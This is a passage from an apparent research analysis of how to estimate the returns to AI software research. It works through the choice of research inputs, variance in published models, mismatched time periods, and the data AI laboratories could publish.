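But the same effect must also have applied in the past. If compute grew at 1.3 a year and efficiency at 1.10, the effective supply of experiments grew at 2.4. Research input then grew at 0.67 · 2.4 + 0.33 · 0.85 = 1.89, which gives an r of 0.58. The corrected value of 0.32 was too low, but r is still below 1. This argument holds only for experiments on models of a fixed ability, since better algorithms don't change the number of near-frontier experiments.

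Davidson and Houlden's estimate of r, 1.2, shows how much depends on this judgment. They reach it in six steps. They define r as λα/β, where α is the weight on labor, so multiplying their estimate by a labor share would make the same correction twice.

1. They start with an r of 1.4 for computer vision.
2. They double it to 2.8, because more efficient training also makes it possible to train more capable models.
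3. They raise it to 4 to include improvements made after pretraining.
4. They lower it to 3 because experiment compute would stop growing.
5. They lower it to 1.7 because researchers would no longer find easy gains by moving to larger models.
6. They lower it to 1.2 because they expect returns to get worse as software approaches its limits.

The fourth step lowers r by a quarter, while Ho and Whitfill's correction would lower it by two thirds. Davidson and Houlden justify the smaller reduction partly by arguing that the most important experiments are close to full size and that their number hasn't risen. If the fourth step lowered r by two thirds and the other steps stayed the same, the final value would be about 0.5. A reduction of one half, which would match the labor weight of 0.5 in their model, would give about 0.8. Their conclusion that progress would probably accelerate at first thus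 depends on how the supply of useful experiments has changed, and they had no direct data on that.

### How much of the uncertainty comes from the input?

Tadepalli's variance analysis uses 200,000 random draws of six parameters, and AI progress became self-accelerating in 49% of them. Efficiency growth accounts for 45% of the variance in that outcome and input growth for 11%, which seems to suggest that better input data should be a low priority. Learning all five parameters other than efficiency growth would remove only 24% of the variance.

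These percentages depend on the range that Tadepalli allowed for each parameter. Efficiency growth could vary almost fivefold, from 0.42 to 2.02, but input growth less than twofold, from 0.64 to 1.15. The upper figure for input growth comes from Ho and Whitfill's combined index of staff and compute, but Tadepalli uses it only as a high value for labor growth because the model doesn't include experiment compute. The lower figure is as far below the central value as 1.15 is above it on a logarithmic scale, and isn't based on separate evidence.

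The logarithm of r is the logarithm of efficiency growth minus the logarithm of input growth, which shows how a wider range for input would change the result. The shares below are for the variance of ln r, which differs slightly from the outcome Tadepalli studied.

| Range for input growth | Choices it covers | Share of variance in ln r from input |
|---|---|---|
| 0.64–1.15 | Tadepalli's range | 15% |
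| 0.60–1.3 | Research staff to compute alone | 24% |
| 0.28–1.3 | Also a constant number of near-frontier experiments | 55% |

The last row probably exaggerates the input's importance, because it assumes that all values in a very wide range are equally likely on a logarithmic scale. Still, the choice of input could add as much uncertainty as efficiency growth does. Tadepalli's analysis can't show this because it fixes the type of input in advance.

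The choice of input also changes how often the simulation meets its condition on efficiency, that r exceeds 1. Tadepalli reports that r exceeds 1 in 56% of draws. If the distribution for efficiency growth stays the same, fixing input growth at 1.15 would lower this share to about 29%, and fixing it at 0.60 would raise it to about 86%.

There are good reasons for Tadepalli's emphasis on efficiency growth, because estimates of it disagree even more than estimates of input. Tadepalli combines four sources:

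- Falling prices for running openly available models at a fixed score on a science test, after adjusting for cheaper hardware, imply a rate of 1.17 a year. This source gets half the weight.
- The pretraining compute needed for a given performance in 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 implies 0.99.
- Image recognition implies 0.92.
- The part of past gains that doesn't depend on model size implies only 0.09.

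The last figure comes from experiments that account for a total efficiency gain of 6,930-fold between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefits grow with model size explain 2,700-fold of that gain, leaving a factor of about 2.6 from other changes over the whole period. Dividing the four rates by staff growth of 0.86 gives values of r from 0.10 to 1.4. Ho's best guess of tenfold yearly progress would give an r of 2.7.

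Better efficiency data alone wouldn't determine r, because the values in the first table would still range from 0.85 to 3.9 even if everyone agreed that efficiency triples each year. Better input data alone would leave an even wider range. A laboratory that wants to reduce the uncertainty should measure both input and efficiency for the same research program.

### Growth rates from different years

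Many estimates compare efficiency growth in one period with input growth in another. Tadepalli's staff data begin in late 2022. The price data run from April 2024 to November 2025, while most of the other efficiency data cover roughly the decade from 2012. Tadepalli lists this mismatch as a limitation. Cunningham and colleagues likewise combine an efficiency estimate published in 2024 with staff growth up to 2025.

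This matters because laboratories began hiring much faster after 2022. Dividing the pretraining efficiency growth rate of 0.99 by OpenAI's earlier staff growth rate of 0.32 gives an r of 3.1, while dividing it by the later rate of 0.85 gives 1.2. Neither estimate is reliable, because the efficiency data begin before OpenAI existed and cover many other developers. If efficiency has also been growing faster in recent years, dividing the older efficiency rate by the newer hiring rate will make r too low.

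Measuring research input and efficiency over the same calendar years may not be enough, because research takes time to affect released models. Suppose staff growth rises from 0.32 to 0.85 at the start of 2023, efficiency grows at 1.10 in 2023 and 2024, and research takes a year to produce results. The relevant staff growth is then the average for 2022 and 2023, which is 0.59. This gives an r of 1.9, compared with 1.3 if the analyst ignores the delay. Using a cumulative stock of research as the input reduces the effect of a sudden hiring boom, but the analyst still has to shift the dates to account for the delay.

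For 2026, measuring research input by staff growth alone would also leave out the fast-growing work of AI agents. Any efficiency gains from that work would make r look higher than it was.

### What laboratories could publish

Cunningham and colleagues list data that laboratories could measure and, in their view, feasibly share. Each item would reduce a particular error. The values of r start from efficiency growth of 1.10 and the combined index of 1.15, unless otherwise noted in the table.

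| Data requested | Error it would reduce | Effect on r in the examples |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of models released since 2024 | Using outdated efficiency growth | 0.96 if efficiency triples each year, 2.0 if it grows tenfold |
| Efficiency gains at several model sizes | Treating gains from larger models as new discoveries | 0.35 at the 1.5-fold yearly rate estimated for small models, 0.80 at the 2.5-fold rate for frontier models |
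| Staff by seniority and by research or engineering role | Using total staff in place of research staff | Labor-only ratio of 1.3 or 1.8; combined ratio of 0.96 or 1.03 |
| Experiment compute by research area and year | Using company-wide compute or a fixed ratio to training compute | 0.83 to 1.3 |
| Research inference compute by area and year | Leaving out AI work or giving it the wrong weight | 0.96 without it, 0.88 with monthly weights, 0.71 with a fixed 5% weight |
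| Share of technical advances that AI produced | Guessing how much research labor AI work is worth | 0.88 or 0.62, if AI adds 0.30 or 1.90 to log labor in one year |
| Yearly research spending, with a price index built by the laboratory | Adjusting spending with the wrong prices | 1.15 with wages, 0.96 with a mixed index, 0.87 with compute prices, if spending grows at 1.00 |
| Trials or manager surveys that vary labor and compute | Assuming how easily one replaces the other | With fixed chips, anywhere from 0 to 0.96 |
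| Spending on data | Leaving out the people and companies that improve training data | Unknown |

The staff breakdown matters a great deal when dividing by staff growth alone, but very little when using the combined index, because research staff have only a third of the weight. Data on experiment compute are more useful than the staff breakdown for the combined index, because compute has the larger weight and its growth is so uncertain.

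Trials that vary labor and compute would help most with forecasts that assume a fixed stock of chips. Data on companies' past choices isn't a good substitute, as Whitfill and Wu's two conflicting results show.

The request for experiment compute could also cover the size of each experiment and whether its result held in the final model. Spending by research area and year would show how fast the total is growing, but not whether researchers are running more near-frontier experiments or many more small ones. If laboratories reported these details as well, outsiders could tell whether the number of useful experiments has grown by more or less than 13% a year.
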